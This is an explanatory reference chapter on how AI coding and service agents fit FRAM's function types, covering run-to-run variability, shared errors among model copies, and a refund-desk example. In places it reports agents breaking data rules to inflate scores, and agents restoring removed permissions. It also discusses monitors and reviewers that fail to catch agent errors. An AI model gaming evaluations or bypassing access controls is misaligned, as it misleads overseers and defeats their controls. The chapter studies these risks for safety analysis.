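Speed and scale affect how far a mistake spreads before anyone notices it. A developer who misunderstands a security rule may write a few bad changes before a colleague points out the mistake. An agent with the same misunderstanding can make that mistake in many sessions in one afternoon.

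Social accountability means that people expect to answer to others for their work. FRAM's glossary already counts other people's expectations and a person's self-regulation as forms of control. In the coding-agent model, the controls on the agent are the developer's approvals, the standing instructions, and the permissions and sandbox settings (a sandbox is a restricted environment for running code). None of these is a social control. An analyst could record this difference between people and agents under the control aspect without adding a fourth type.

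Situational awareness is knowing what is going on around the task. A developer may know that another team relies on a piece of code that looks unused, while an agent knows this only if the information is in its context or it looks it up. Carlucci and colleagues cite no evidence for either missing restraint, and the first needs some qualification because most models in the experiment by Bito and colleagues conformed more when their vote would affect a later evaluation. Agents can respond to the prospect of being judged, although they usually do not face the consequences after the run ends.

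The glossary suggests another reason why agents fit neither the human nor the technological type. Under its bimodal principle, nobody can replace a human "component" the way they would replace a technological one. An agent's work varies by degrees, as a person's does, but a company can replace the agent as easily as any other software.

### Two patterns that depend on this description

One of these patterns is the model swap discontinuity, in which monitoring stays calibrated to a model the company has already replaced. This could happen if the company releases a model internally before finishing its tests or building suitable monitors.

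People's habits can become outdated in the same way. According to Hollnagel, variability and adjustments come to match over time in a stable workplace, and this match is the basis of effective everyday work. For instance, reviewers may learn that an agent handles databases well but mishandles passwords, and so check its password code more closely. If a new model has the opposite weaknesses, experienced reviewers will concentrate on the wrong parts of the code.

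In the other pattern, rationale-anchored review, the human reviewer receives the code together with the agent's explanation. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, and then tends to check that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently. For example, if an agent removes a permission check and explains that an earlier step already covers it, the reviewer may confirm that the earlier step exists without asking whether it covers every case. Carlucci and colleagues say that this does not depend on time pressure and that even a careful reviewer is anchored by the explanation.

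The model swap is the better argument for a new type, because none of FRAM's defaults predicts an overnight change in a performer that also varies from run to run. The anchoring of reviewers by agents' explanations is a weaker argument, because human developers' explanations can anchor a reviewer just as well. Agents may make anchoring worse by producing more code and explaining all of it fluently, but the study does not measure this.

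### Limits of the study

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they modelled work as companies describe it, although FRAM analysts should model what people actually do. They modelled a generic company and assumed some safeguards that a particular developer may not have. Without operational data, they could not confirm that the patterns occur or estimate how severe they are, so they did not rank them.

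Like other FRAM analyses, the study presumes that performers are doing their best under imperfect conditions.

A language model helped to identify the couplings and suggest patterns, so the researchers describe these as candidates and not a complete list. They discarded two early candidates. One involved the agent leaking data through side effects, which was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software quality management.

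The study is therefore good evidence that the technological default is awkward to apply to an agent, and that an analyst who drops it can find plausible risks. It is weaker evidence about how much agents vary, because the researchers reasoned from how agents work and did not measure variation across repeated runs.

### Other ways of fitting AI into the method

Other researchers have adapted FRAM to AI and robots without adding a type. In *Using FRAM to Model and Improve AI-Human Interactions in Legal Contract Checking*, Slater and Kunzler (2025) propose treating "AI and human actors equally as dynamic functions". In their model, a person drafts a contract and an AI system looks for missing clauses, inconsistencies and risky wording. People then filter its suggestions, revise the draft and approve the final version.

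The researchers gave each function a probability of error and simulated the whole process. The estimated error rate was about 8% under ideal conditions and 26.1% with tight deadlines, a drifting AI model and tired reviewers. Extra senior review, stricter guidelines for filtering the AI's suggestions and peer audits reduced the rate to about 12%. These figures depend on the assigned probabilities. They also do not show how much the AI contributed to the increase, because the deadlines, the model and the reviewers all got worse together.

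The equal treatment does not extend to the sources of variation. Slater and Kunzler attribute the AI's variation to model updates, prompt design and data drift (changes over time in the data the system handles), and human variation to fatigue, time constraints, expertise and trust. A separate list of sources for each kind of performer is part of what a function type provides.

In an earlier paper, Slater started from a misfit much like the one in the coding-agent study. Describing machines as automata leaves out how people adapt, while describing machines in human terms overstates how adaptable they are. Carlucci and colleagues take this misfit as a reason to consider a new category, but Slater takes it as a reason to describe human and machine functions in a shared vocabulary.

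*Interdependence analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective* (Adriaensen, Berx and colleagues, 2022) uses co-agency, or what people and machines do together, as its unit of analysis. It applies the idea to a hypothetical warehouse with collaborative robots and describes shared awareness in terms of observable interactions. This approach would suit rationale-anchored review, which happens between an agent and a reviewer, but it is less helpful to an analyst who needs an initial estimate of how the agent's code will vary.

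Slater and Hill write in *Quantifying human factors in complex sociotechnical systems using the FRAM* that human functions can adapt to variability in a way "not normally found (unless designed in)" in technological functions. They propose giving functions limits of tolerability, which define how much variability a function can accept before it fails or needs a back-up. The exception in brackets matters for agents because developers design them to retry after errors and work around missing information. On this view, an agent could remain a technological function with unusually wide limits.

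Engineers outside FRAM have also extended older classifications to cover AI. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) expands a taxonomy used in the car industry so that one analysis can cover both physical and AI components. Its case study is an autonomous driving feature. This is only a partial precedent for a fourth type, because a failure mode describes how a function goes wrong, while a FRAM type is used to predict how a function will vary based on who or what performs it.

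### What a fourth type would have to specify

The description of a new type should cover at least what Hollnagel's guide gives for the existing types: frequency and amplitude, internal and external sources, and when potential variability becomes actual. For agents, it should also cover how much copies of an agent vary together and what happens when the version changes. The specification below is original to this reference and does not come from the FRAM literature. Its values are starting assumptions for an analyst who has no measurements.

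| Entry | Proposed default for an agent |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High, because the work can change from one step or run to the next |
| Amplitude | Large, from excellent to badly wrong |
| Internal sources | Random sampling, limits of ability, biases from training, earlier mistakes that remain in the context |
| External sources | Instructions, permissions, task descriptions, tools, data |
| When potential variability becomes actual | Under nominal conditions as well as poor ones |
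| Variation between copies | Partly shared wherever copies use the same model, instructions or settings |
| Version change | Earlier estimates expire until somebody repeats the tests |

The first two entries are the same as for human functions, so the case for a new type depends on the others.

Under both existing rules, good enough conditions keep potential variability from becoming actual. Good conditions help an agent too, but it normally continues to sample at random however good they are. The resulting variation does not always reach the output.

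The entry for copies matters most when one agent checks another. Suppose a coding agent leaves a security flaw in one change out of ten, and an AI reviewer misses one flaw out of ten. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the kinds of flaws the agent leaves, one change in a hundred gets through with a flaw. If the reviewer misses exactly the kinds of flaws the agent leaves, one change in ten does. Carlucci and colleagues raise this concern about both the AI reviewer and the monitoring model in their scenario.

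For a larger group of copies, an analyst can express shared variation as a correlation. Suppose the quality scores of individual copies have variance σ², and the scores of any two copies have correlation ρ. The average score of n copies then has this variance:

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

If the correlation between copies, ρ, is 0, the average of 100 copies has only 1% of the variance of a single copy, because good and bad results mostly cancel out. If ρ is 0.2, the figure is 20.8%, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 20%. A company that runs hundreds of copies therefore cannot rely on their errors to average out. People who trained together also share some habits, but FRAM's default description of human functions does not include this.

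To fill in the entry for version changes, an analyst must be able to distinguish a new version from an agent that is merely responding to events. The automaton that Slater compares with a FRAM function has five parts: sets of inputs, outputs and internal states, a rule for moving to the next state, and a rule for choosing an output. In an agent, the text in the context is part of the state, and with random sampling the output rule gives probabilities instead of a single output. A new message changes the state but not the rules, whereas a new model changes the rules. An analyst can learn about the rules by observing many runs, but what they have learned may no longer hold once the rules change.

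The fourth type also needs a boundary. Oda and colleagues, in the proceedings edited by Macedo and Pierce, gave part of code review to an automatic style checker, and a checker that applies fixed rules can stay in the technological type. An AI reviewer is harder to place. Carlucci and colleagues override the low-variability default for the agent that writes code, but they group the AI reviewer with tests and security scanners, whose precision they describe as relatively stable, even though the agent and the reviewer are both language models. This judgement may be right, because the reviewer has a narrower job, but it suggests that variability can depend as much on the job as on what performs it.

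One possible boundary is OpenAI's requirement that the model control the course of the work. That boundary would exclude a reviewer that reads a change once and returns a score, even if it uses the same model as the agent. An analyst would then have to remember that the two can share variation even though they are different types.

### Objections and replies

The human type covers both an experienced surgeon and a trainee on their first day, and a type for agents would be just as broad. One agent fills in forms using two tools, another works on a codebase for a day, and different models handle the same task differently. If these differences are too great for a single default, the same objection applies to the human type.

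Assuming that a steady agent varies a lot is also the less serious mistake, because the team wastes some time on testing, whereas a team that assumes a variable agent is steady may never test it. A cautious default is therefore reasonable even if it is wrong for many agents. It becomes less useful when agents perform most of the functions in a model, because the team then can't tell which functions to examine first.

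A type defined today may also become outdated. In April 2025, Slater and Kunzler recommended using AI tools for contract review to detect anomalies, not to draft autonomously. By mid-2026, Carlucci and colleagues were modelling agents that write and run code in sessions lasting up to a day. Defaults can stay in use after the technology they describe has changed. The idea that technology is relatively stable appeared in Macchi's 2010 thesis and was still in ICAO's 2024 guidance.

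Supporters of a new type could reduce this problem by basing it on features that change more slowly than an agent's skills, such as random sampling, identical copies and replacement by the supplier. They could also give the default a date and review it regularly. The type would still not be permanent. For example, if agents kept learning separately after deployment, identical copies would gradually diverge, and the entry for shared variation would need revision.

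Another worry is that adding one new type will lead to many. People could argue for separate types for robots, learning spam filters and groups of agents. Hollnagel sees it as an advantage that FRAM does not need large taxonomies, which can be cumbersome and "artificially constrain the depth and breadth of an analysis". He is writing about describing small and large processes in the same way, not about function types, but a long list of types could have the same effect.

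Functions with more than one kind of performer add to the problem. In the coding-agent model, software, a language model and a person all help integrate a change. Hollnagel's guide mentions "interactive" functions, which a machine performs together with people, but gives them no default variability of their own. An analyst can split such a function into parts with one performer each instead of creating a type for every combination, since the guide allows analysts to break down a function that varies significantly.

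FRAM's users could also admit a new type only if it leads to a prediction that the existing types do not, and that would change an analyst's recommendations. Language-model agents seem to pass this test because their copies share variation and their versions change, but ordinary software also runs in identical copies, and a faulty update can disable thousands of computers at once. Entries for shared variation and version changes would therefore be useful for technological functions in general. If FRAM added them there, the remaining argument for a fourth type would be that agents vary widely even under nominal conditions, which an analyst can already record by overriding the default.

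## What measurements show about how agents vary and adjust

Tests can settle whether agents vary widely under nominal conditions, as well as most of the other points on which the views about classification disagree. The technological default is right if an agent does the same job equally well every time, while the human default is a fair substitute if the agent varies as widely as a person. The case for new entries in FRAM also depends on evidence that copies of an agent make the same mistakes and that behaviour changes between versions. Several research groups measured these things in 2025 and 2026, mostly by giving agents the same task many times.

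### The same task many times

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Automated tests decide whether each fix works. The researchers ran every combination of three models, two agent programs and two randomness settings ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 runs. Overall scores were fairly steady, with the best and worst of the ten rounds differing by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points for any one combination.

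Results on individual problems were much less steady. An agent built on the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems in an average round. Given five attempts at each problem, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times.

Researchers call the rate of succeeding every time pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p and its runs are independent, the probability that all k runs succeed is:

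pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten will therefore complete five runs without a failure 59% of the time, and ten runs 35% of the time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs are often not independent. The formula also applies to one task at a time, so using an average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 50%, but the first gets all five runs right on 3% of tasks and the second on 50%. The second agent does not vary when a task is repeated, although it fails half of the tasks.

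Researchers avoid this problem by calculating pass^k for each task and then averaging across tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, they calculate pass^k as the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. For eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible selections contain only successes, so pass^k is 22%.

Two other studies report the same kind of gap. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer, and *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 87 tasks five times with Anthropic's Sonnet. The last column below applies p^k to the average success rate, which gives the result that would be expected if every task were equally hard for the agent.

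| Agent | Source | Attempts | Average success | Success at least once | Success every time | Every time, if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5 | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 10 | 57.6% (from three runs) | About 78% | About 36% | 0.4% |
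| Sonnet | *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* | 5 | 19.3% | 27.6% | 13.8% | 0.03% |

All four agents succeed on every run of a task far more often than the predictions in the last column, which means that much of their failure is concentrated in tasks they nearly always fail. But a large part comes from tasks where the result varies between runs. The GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about 36% of tasks, never succeeded on about 22%, and had mixed results on the other 42% or so.

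This fits the "high frequency" of FRAM's human default, since performance can change from one run to the next with nothing else changing. Whether "large amplitude" also fits depends on the task and the model. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, the median task's score had a standard deviation of only 0.007 across repeats, compared with 0.350 for the tasks that did vary. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, includes an expense claim on which one Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, and a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 all three times.

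Most of these tests count a run as a pass or a fail, which can make small differences look large. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, used a task with a continuous score instead. Each agent had to improve a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148, and the agents' versions typically scored about 0.74. The researchers ran each of six pairings of an agent program and a model 52 times, with the same data, instructions, computing budget and type of machine.

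For the median pairing, identical runs had a standard deviation of 0.0107, or roughly two-fifths of the typical improvement. The averages of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. A team that tried each pairing three times would have ranked two of them in the wrong order 28% to 44% of the time. Every pairing usually did a useful job, though, so these runs look like competent attempts of uneven quality.

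Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's rules on data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Excluding all ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. An analyst who looked only at the scores would have mistaken rule-breaking runs for the agents' best work.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency remained low for all 15 models and improved much less over the two years than accuracy did. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger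 ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so they can vary more from one run to the next.

They also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but performed them in different orders. As with the refund agent, whether this counts as variation in FRAM depends on how finely the analyst divides the job.

### Why output differs with random sampling switched off

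Removing the random draw does not restore the technological default, because agents still vary without it. Developers control the draw with a setting called temperature, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token. Many reasoning models do not let users change this setting. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the spread between rounds was no smaller at temperature 0, and for one agent built on the model Qwen3-32B the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

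Part of the explanation is that server load changes the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how they are rounded, as Thinking Machines described. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it stores as 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it stores as 101. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the calculation may repeat exactly for a given group of requests but give a different result when the same request is processed in another group.

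Such differences are tiny and usually harmless. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compared several models and types of processor, found that they hardly affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. In that range, alternative tokens can be close enough in probability that a small difference changes which one ranks first. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and produced quite different solutions.

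The rest of the variation comes from outside the model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the random draw by setting the temperature to 0, and removed the grouping effect by using software whose results do not depend on which requests the server groups together. One model, OpenCUA, still solved 25.9% of tasks on average but only 18.0% in all three runs. The remaining differences presumably began with changes on the screen, such as a window that opened a moment later.

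Removing the random draw can also make an agent worse. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview's success rate with one agent program fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Of the three models that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested, two became more consistent and one became less consistent.

These results count against FRAM's rule that the potential variability of technology does not become actual under nominal conditions. The agents varied even though no server was overloaded, no tool was broken and nobody misused them. The results also qualify the idea that random sampling is the main internal source of an agent's variation, since an agent still varies without it.

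### Harmless rewording and unclear instructions

People usually do the same thing when a request is reworded. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model write five paraphrases of every task, and found that models differed widely in how much the paraphrases affected them. The newest models generally did somewhat better, but many remained vulnerable.

The effect is clearest in small models. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), four small models carried out instructions in a simulated science laboratory. Paraphrasing the instructions reduced their scores by 10.1% to 20.3%. Rewording the action made almost no difference, but replacing an object's name with a synonym cut the average score from 50.9 to 29.9. The agents then had to find an object whose name in the simulation differed from the one in their instructions.

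*Read and Ignore* (2026) suggests that some features of an agent's behaviour persist when its prompt is reworded. The study placed agents in public service settings without giving them a goal, and tested two rewordings of each prompt on two small models. Llama-3.1-8B kept producing documents and did not stop by itself, while Qwen2.5-7B read the same files repeatedly and mostly wrote nothing. Each model showed its own pattern under every wording, but how often it did so varied widely. Llama produced documents in 30% to 100% of runs. In an education scenario, the share of runs in which Qwen stated that it needed an instruction was 60% under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under the other.

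In FRAM, this variation reaches the agent through a coupling. Two wordings that are equally precise for a clerk may differ in precision for an agent, and an analyst cannot detect the difference by reading them as a person would.

The same coupling can reduce variation. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote their task instructions to spell out what counted as success. The share of tasks that the GPT-5 agent solved in all three runs rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. When a simulated user also pointed out what was wrong after a failed attempt, and the agent could try again up to five times, the share reached 63.2%. Another model, Kimi, went from 35.7% to 63.4%. So some of the variation that seems to come from the agent itself is a response to vague instructions, which it interprets differently from run to run. The rewritten instructions drew on the grading scripts, so few real users could write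 instructions this exact.

### Changes over time

Changing an agent's model may affect its work less than simply rerunning it does. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka moved three of their agent programs from GLM-5.3 Flash to its larger relative, GLM-5.3, and again ran each 52 times. The average score rose by 0.0091, which is too much to be chance over so many runs but less than one standard deviation between identical runs. The smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs of each model. The gain also depended on the software around the model, as one agent program gained 0.0152, more than twice as much as the others.

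Someone who receives one piece of work might not notice a change of this size, but a manager who tracks monthly averages would. This complicates the comparison with FRAM's organisational functions, which by default change rarely but by a large amount.

An average can also hide changes in opposite directions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the firm's general index but 3 points lower on its index for coding agents. Most of the loss came from a 14-point drop on one test, in which the new model left out key facts more often. In FRAM terms, such answers are imprecise because they are incomplete. A company that upgraded because of the general index could have made one of its functions worse. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its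 Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the larger GPT-6.2 Astra, saying that it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants, a weakness that had seemed to be gone. This is one commentator's judgement, though it draws on other users' reactions.

Agents' performance can change greatly over several months. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% without human help in March 2026 and 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The figures do not show how much of the improvement came from new models, better tools or researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Whatever the cause, a FRAM model that used the March figures would have been badly out of date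 by October.

Users do not always know when part of an agent has changed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the version of every agent program and the name of every model, but they could not fix what the hosting company ran under that name, so the variation they measured includes any changes the company made during the study. Estimates of variability can also be unstable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports two rounds of tests with Sonnet under the same settings. In one, 25.3% of the 87 tasks varied between repeats. In the other, which used 50 of those tasks, 46.0% did. Either the smaller set had a higher proportion of tasks prone to vary or the agent behaved differently in the two rounds. A figure measured on one set of tasks may therefore not hold for another.

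### Mistakes that copies and models share

The tests with Sonnet also give a rough value for how much copies of one agent vary together. The variance of its scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between repeats of the same task. The correlation between two runs on the same task is the first number divided by the sum of both:

ρ = 0.143 ÷ (0.143 + 0.040) = 0.78

The correlation is so high that averaging over a hundred copies removes only about a fifth of the variance. This does not yet distinguish agents from people, because some tasks are hard for everybody. A hundred nurses would also do worse on the same difficult cases.

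*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to comparing models with people. Three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, predicted the answers to 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the result almost unchanged. The average of three forecasts has 85% of the variance of a single forecast when the correlation is 0.77, compared with 47% when it is 0.2.

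The difference from people may be smaller than these figures suggest. If two forecasters give an event a 50% chance and it happens, both are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, so their errors are somewhat correlated even if neither influenced the other. The human range also comes from earlier research on different questions.

A stricter test is whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such agreement was substantially higher between models with the same developer or architecture, and also higher between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more accurate models were more similar on a different measure, which subtracts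 the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Similarity increased only slightly on harder questions, so question difficulty does not explain the trend.

The results of both studies could still reflect accidents of one run rather than lasting shared errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) addresses this by having each model answer every question five times. For any two models, it pairs each answer from one with each answer from the other, giving 25 pairs per question, and counts the pairs in which both answers are wrong in the same way. It uses other models' answers to the same question as the baseline, so a wrong answer that models in general tend to choose does not count as a link specific to those two.

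*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. The measurements support this concern and show that models from different companies also share errors. An entry for shared variation would therefore be too narrow if it applied only to exact copies. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with a single answer. Agents that work through many steps have more chances to diverge, and these studies do not show how correlated their errors would remain.

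### Differences between agents and between jobs

An agent that does not know an answer can guess or decline to answer. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not know the answer to a factual question. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, although only Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on factual knowledge. In FRAM, a wrong guess is an imprecise output that somebody downstream has to detect, while a refusal means that the output does not arrive at all. Two agents that answer equally many questions correctly could therefore need quite different arrangements around them.

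Agents also differ in how consistent their results are. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, several models repeated the same 50 tasks. Results varied between repeats on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent.

An agent's success rate can depend as much on the task as on the agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These rates do not show how consistent the agents are. The 25% could mean that they always succeed on a quarter of such tasks and never on the rest, or that they succeed on any of them one time in four.

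*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) measures steadiness by having agents attempt each analytical task three times. The tasks fall into three groups: "go", "divert" and "stop". One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was unreliable on the "stop" tasks and steadier on the "go" tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right in all three attempts, and the same failures kept recurring. An analyst should expect consistently poor output on those tasks, which neither the human default nor the default proposed for agents would predict.

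So a single default for all agents will often be wrong about a particular agent in a particular function. It can still be useful as a first guess, but a team with access to the agent can replace it with a measurement after a few dozen runs.

### Adjustment and scatter

None of this shows whether agents adjust. An adjustment in FRAM's sense fits the work to the conditions, whereas scatter is variation that would have occurred under any conditions. If an agent uses one method one day and another the next, and nothing relevant has changed, that is scatter, even if both methods work. To find adjustment, a researcher has to change the conditions and see whether the agent changes its method in a way that helps.

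Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Successful Strategies Fail* with agents that work through a computer's command line. They started from tasks an agent had already solved and looked for something the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. They then changed that one thing without telling the agent. They kept a changed task only if the old solution now failed and a different one worked, so an agent could seldom succeed by doing what it would have done without the change.

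Seven models attempted the tasks in both forms, five times each. On the largest of three sets, with 140 pairs of tasks, average success fell from 84.1% on the ordinary tasks to 53.4% on the changed ones. On the other two sets it fell from 63.6% to 37.6% and from 56.2% to 39.8%. The agents still solved many tasks that their usual method could not have solved. Success on the ordinary tasks was a poor guide to success on the changed ones. GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 on the ordinary tasks (94.5% against 92.7%) but much worse on the changed ones (61.9% against 74.7%).

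The researchers also had a language model label each step of the runs. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised that something was different in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its approach in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Weaker models more often retried what had just failed. When the instructions described the change in advance, the agents recovered on average 72% of the lost performance, so working out what had changed was a larger obstacle than dealing with it.

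The results may overstate GPT-5.5's performance, because the researchers built the tasks around its solutions and kept only those whose changed version it solved at least once. Each task also had only one change, and the changes were fairly simple.

A successful retry is harder to interpret, because the agent may have judged that the fault was temporary or may retry after every failure. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by controlling which response will work. In some episodes the agent should retry, in others it should switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest no solution remains and it should recognise this. An agent that always retries will do well only in the first kind. By FRAM's definition, its retries are a fixed habit, like the cruise control that opens the throttle on every hill.

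Such habits are common. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes tests in which tools timed out, went missing or returned corrupted data. Agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. Calling a missing tool again achieves nothing, and repeating an action that actually went through can do harm, for example by paying a refund twice. In another of the paper's experiments, software added a note to the tool's result explaining what had gone wrong and which tools could help, and success across four models rose from 10.9% to 28.1%. How well an agent adjusts therefore depends partly on the information it gets from upstream functions.

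Rabanser and colleagues reached a more favourable result. When they made tools fail at random with a probability of 20%, most models did almost as well as without the faults. The two findings are compatible because a random fault often goes away after a retry, whereas the changes made by Singh and colleagues required a new method. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) supports this reading. Leading models were good at working out what unfamiliar tools did, but struggled when the tools' behaviour later changed or when the models had to tell a lasting change from a passing fault.

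For classification, these results are enough to reject the claim that technology does not adjust, at least for the better agents. Those agents changed their methods to suit conditions nobody had described to them, an ability Rasmussen reserved for people. They did this less reliably than familiar work, but the airline crews Woltjer and colleagues studied were also uneven when no procedure fitted. No study here gave people and agents the same unexpected problem, so the evidence does not show which adjusts better.

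Adjustment is also not always desirable. In the folder example, Singh and colleagues count it as a success if the agent restores its own permission to write there and finishes the task. If an administrator had removed that permission on purpose, the same action would bypass a control. This is consistent with FRAM's first principle, that success and failure have the same origins. An analyst who credits an agent with the ability to adjust should therefore also ask which limits it might bypass.

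## How the choice of type changes an analysis

A team will measure how its agent varies only if somebody suspects that it does, and the function type influences what people suspect. The following example, including its figures, is invented to show how much difference this makes. An online shop's refund desk receives 500 requests a day, or 10,000 in a month of twenty working days.

A FRAM model of the desk has three functions. Copies of one language-model agent, with the same model and instructions, perform "to decide a refund request". For each request, a copy reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy and decides how much to pay, if anything. Its decision is the input of "to check the decision", which a person or another model could perform. A decision that passes the check starts "to pay the refund", which an ordinary payment program performs. On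 average, 5% of the agent's decisions are wrong.

### What each type leads the analyst to look for

An analyst who classes deciding as technological and keeps the default will not examine how the decisions vary under normal conditions. The analyst will cover outages, overload and faulty order data, and will recommend better maintenance and a back-up for when the order system is down. These precautions are sensible, but the agent can make all its mistakes while every system is working. If a person does the checking, the default also shifts attention to that person, because FRAM assumes that human functions vary. The analyst may then recommend closer supervision of the checker, who is the only part of the desk that catches the agent's mistakes.

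FRAM's own software does little to correct this. The user has to set a function's type before describing its variability, and the program then lists the usual sources of variability for that type, only as a memory aid (Hollnagel and Hill, 2020, *FRAM Model Visualiser instructions*). The wave symbol appears only on functions that the user has marked as variable, so a technological function that nobody has examined looks the same as one found to be steady.

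An analyst who classifies deciding as a human function starts with better questions. Hollnagel suggests asking how time pressure affects the work, what happens when staffing is short, and whether everyone has the necessary skills. For the agent, the corresponding questions are how busy servers and long request queues affect its work, and whether its instructions explain the refund policy well enough.

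Human reliability assessment offers a more detailed list. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, include a worksheet with eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, the design of the equipment, fitness for duty, and work processes. The worksheet starts from a 1% chance of a wrong diagnosis and multiplies it by a number for each factor. Procedures that are "available, but poor" count as 5. If the refund policy fits that description and everything else is normal, the chance of a wrong decision is:

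0.01 × 5 = 0.05

This figure equals the desk's error rate only because of the numbers used in the example, and a worksheet for nuclear plants is not evidence about refund agents. The worksheet does lead the analyst to a useful recommendation to rewrite the policy, but its "fitness for duty" factor is not useful here.

Classing a function as human also encourages the analyst to look for helpful variation. FRAM's last step is to manage variability, which ICAO summarises as amplifying its positive effects and damping its negative ones. Suppose a customer writes from a new email address, so the agent finds the order by its number instead. An analyst who expects adjustment will want to keep this ability and check whether the agent ever pays without finding the order, whereas one who expects a steady machine has no reason to do either.

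Because the human default does not cover shared errors, the analyst may treat each wrong decision as a separate slip. The analyst may then recommend reviewing a few decisions by each copy of the agent and correcting the copies that do badly. If the mistake comes from the shared instructions, correcting one copy does not fix the others.

An analyst who classes deciding as organisational will look for rare, large changes, such as a revised refund policy, a new model from the supplier, or pressure from managers to pay out less. The analyst will recommend testing every change on past requests before it goes live, warning the people who do the checking, and keeping the old version available. These measures would help with some of the worst problems the desk could have. But the analyst may not notice that two customers with identical requests got different answers on the same afternoon. Because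 changes are expected to be rare, a review every few months may also seem enough, but that is too slow for a problem that starts and ends within a day.

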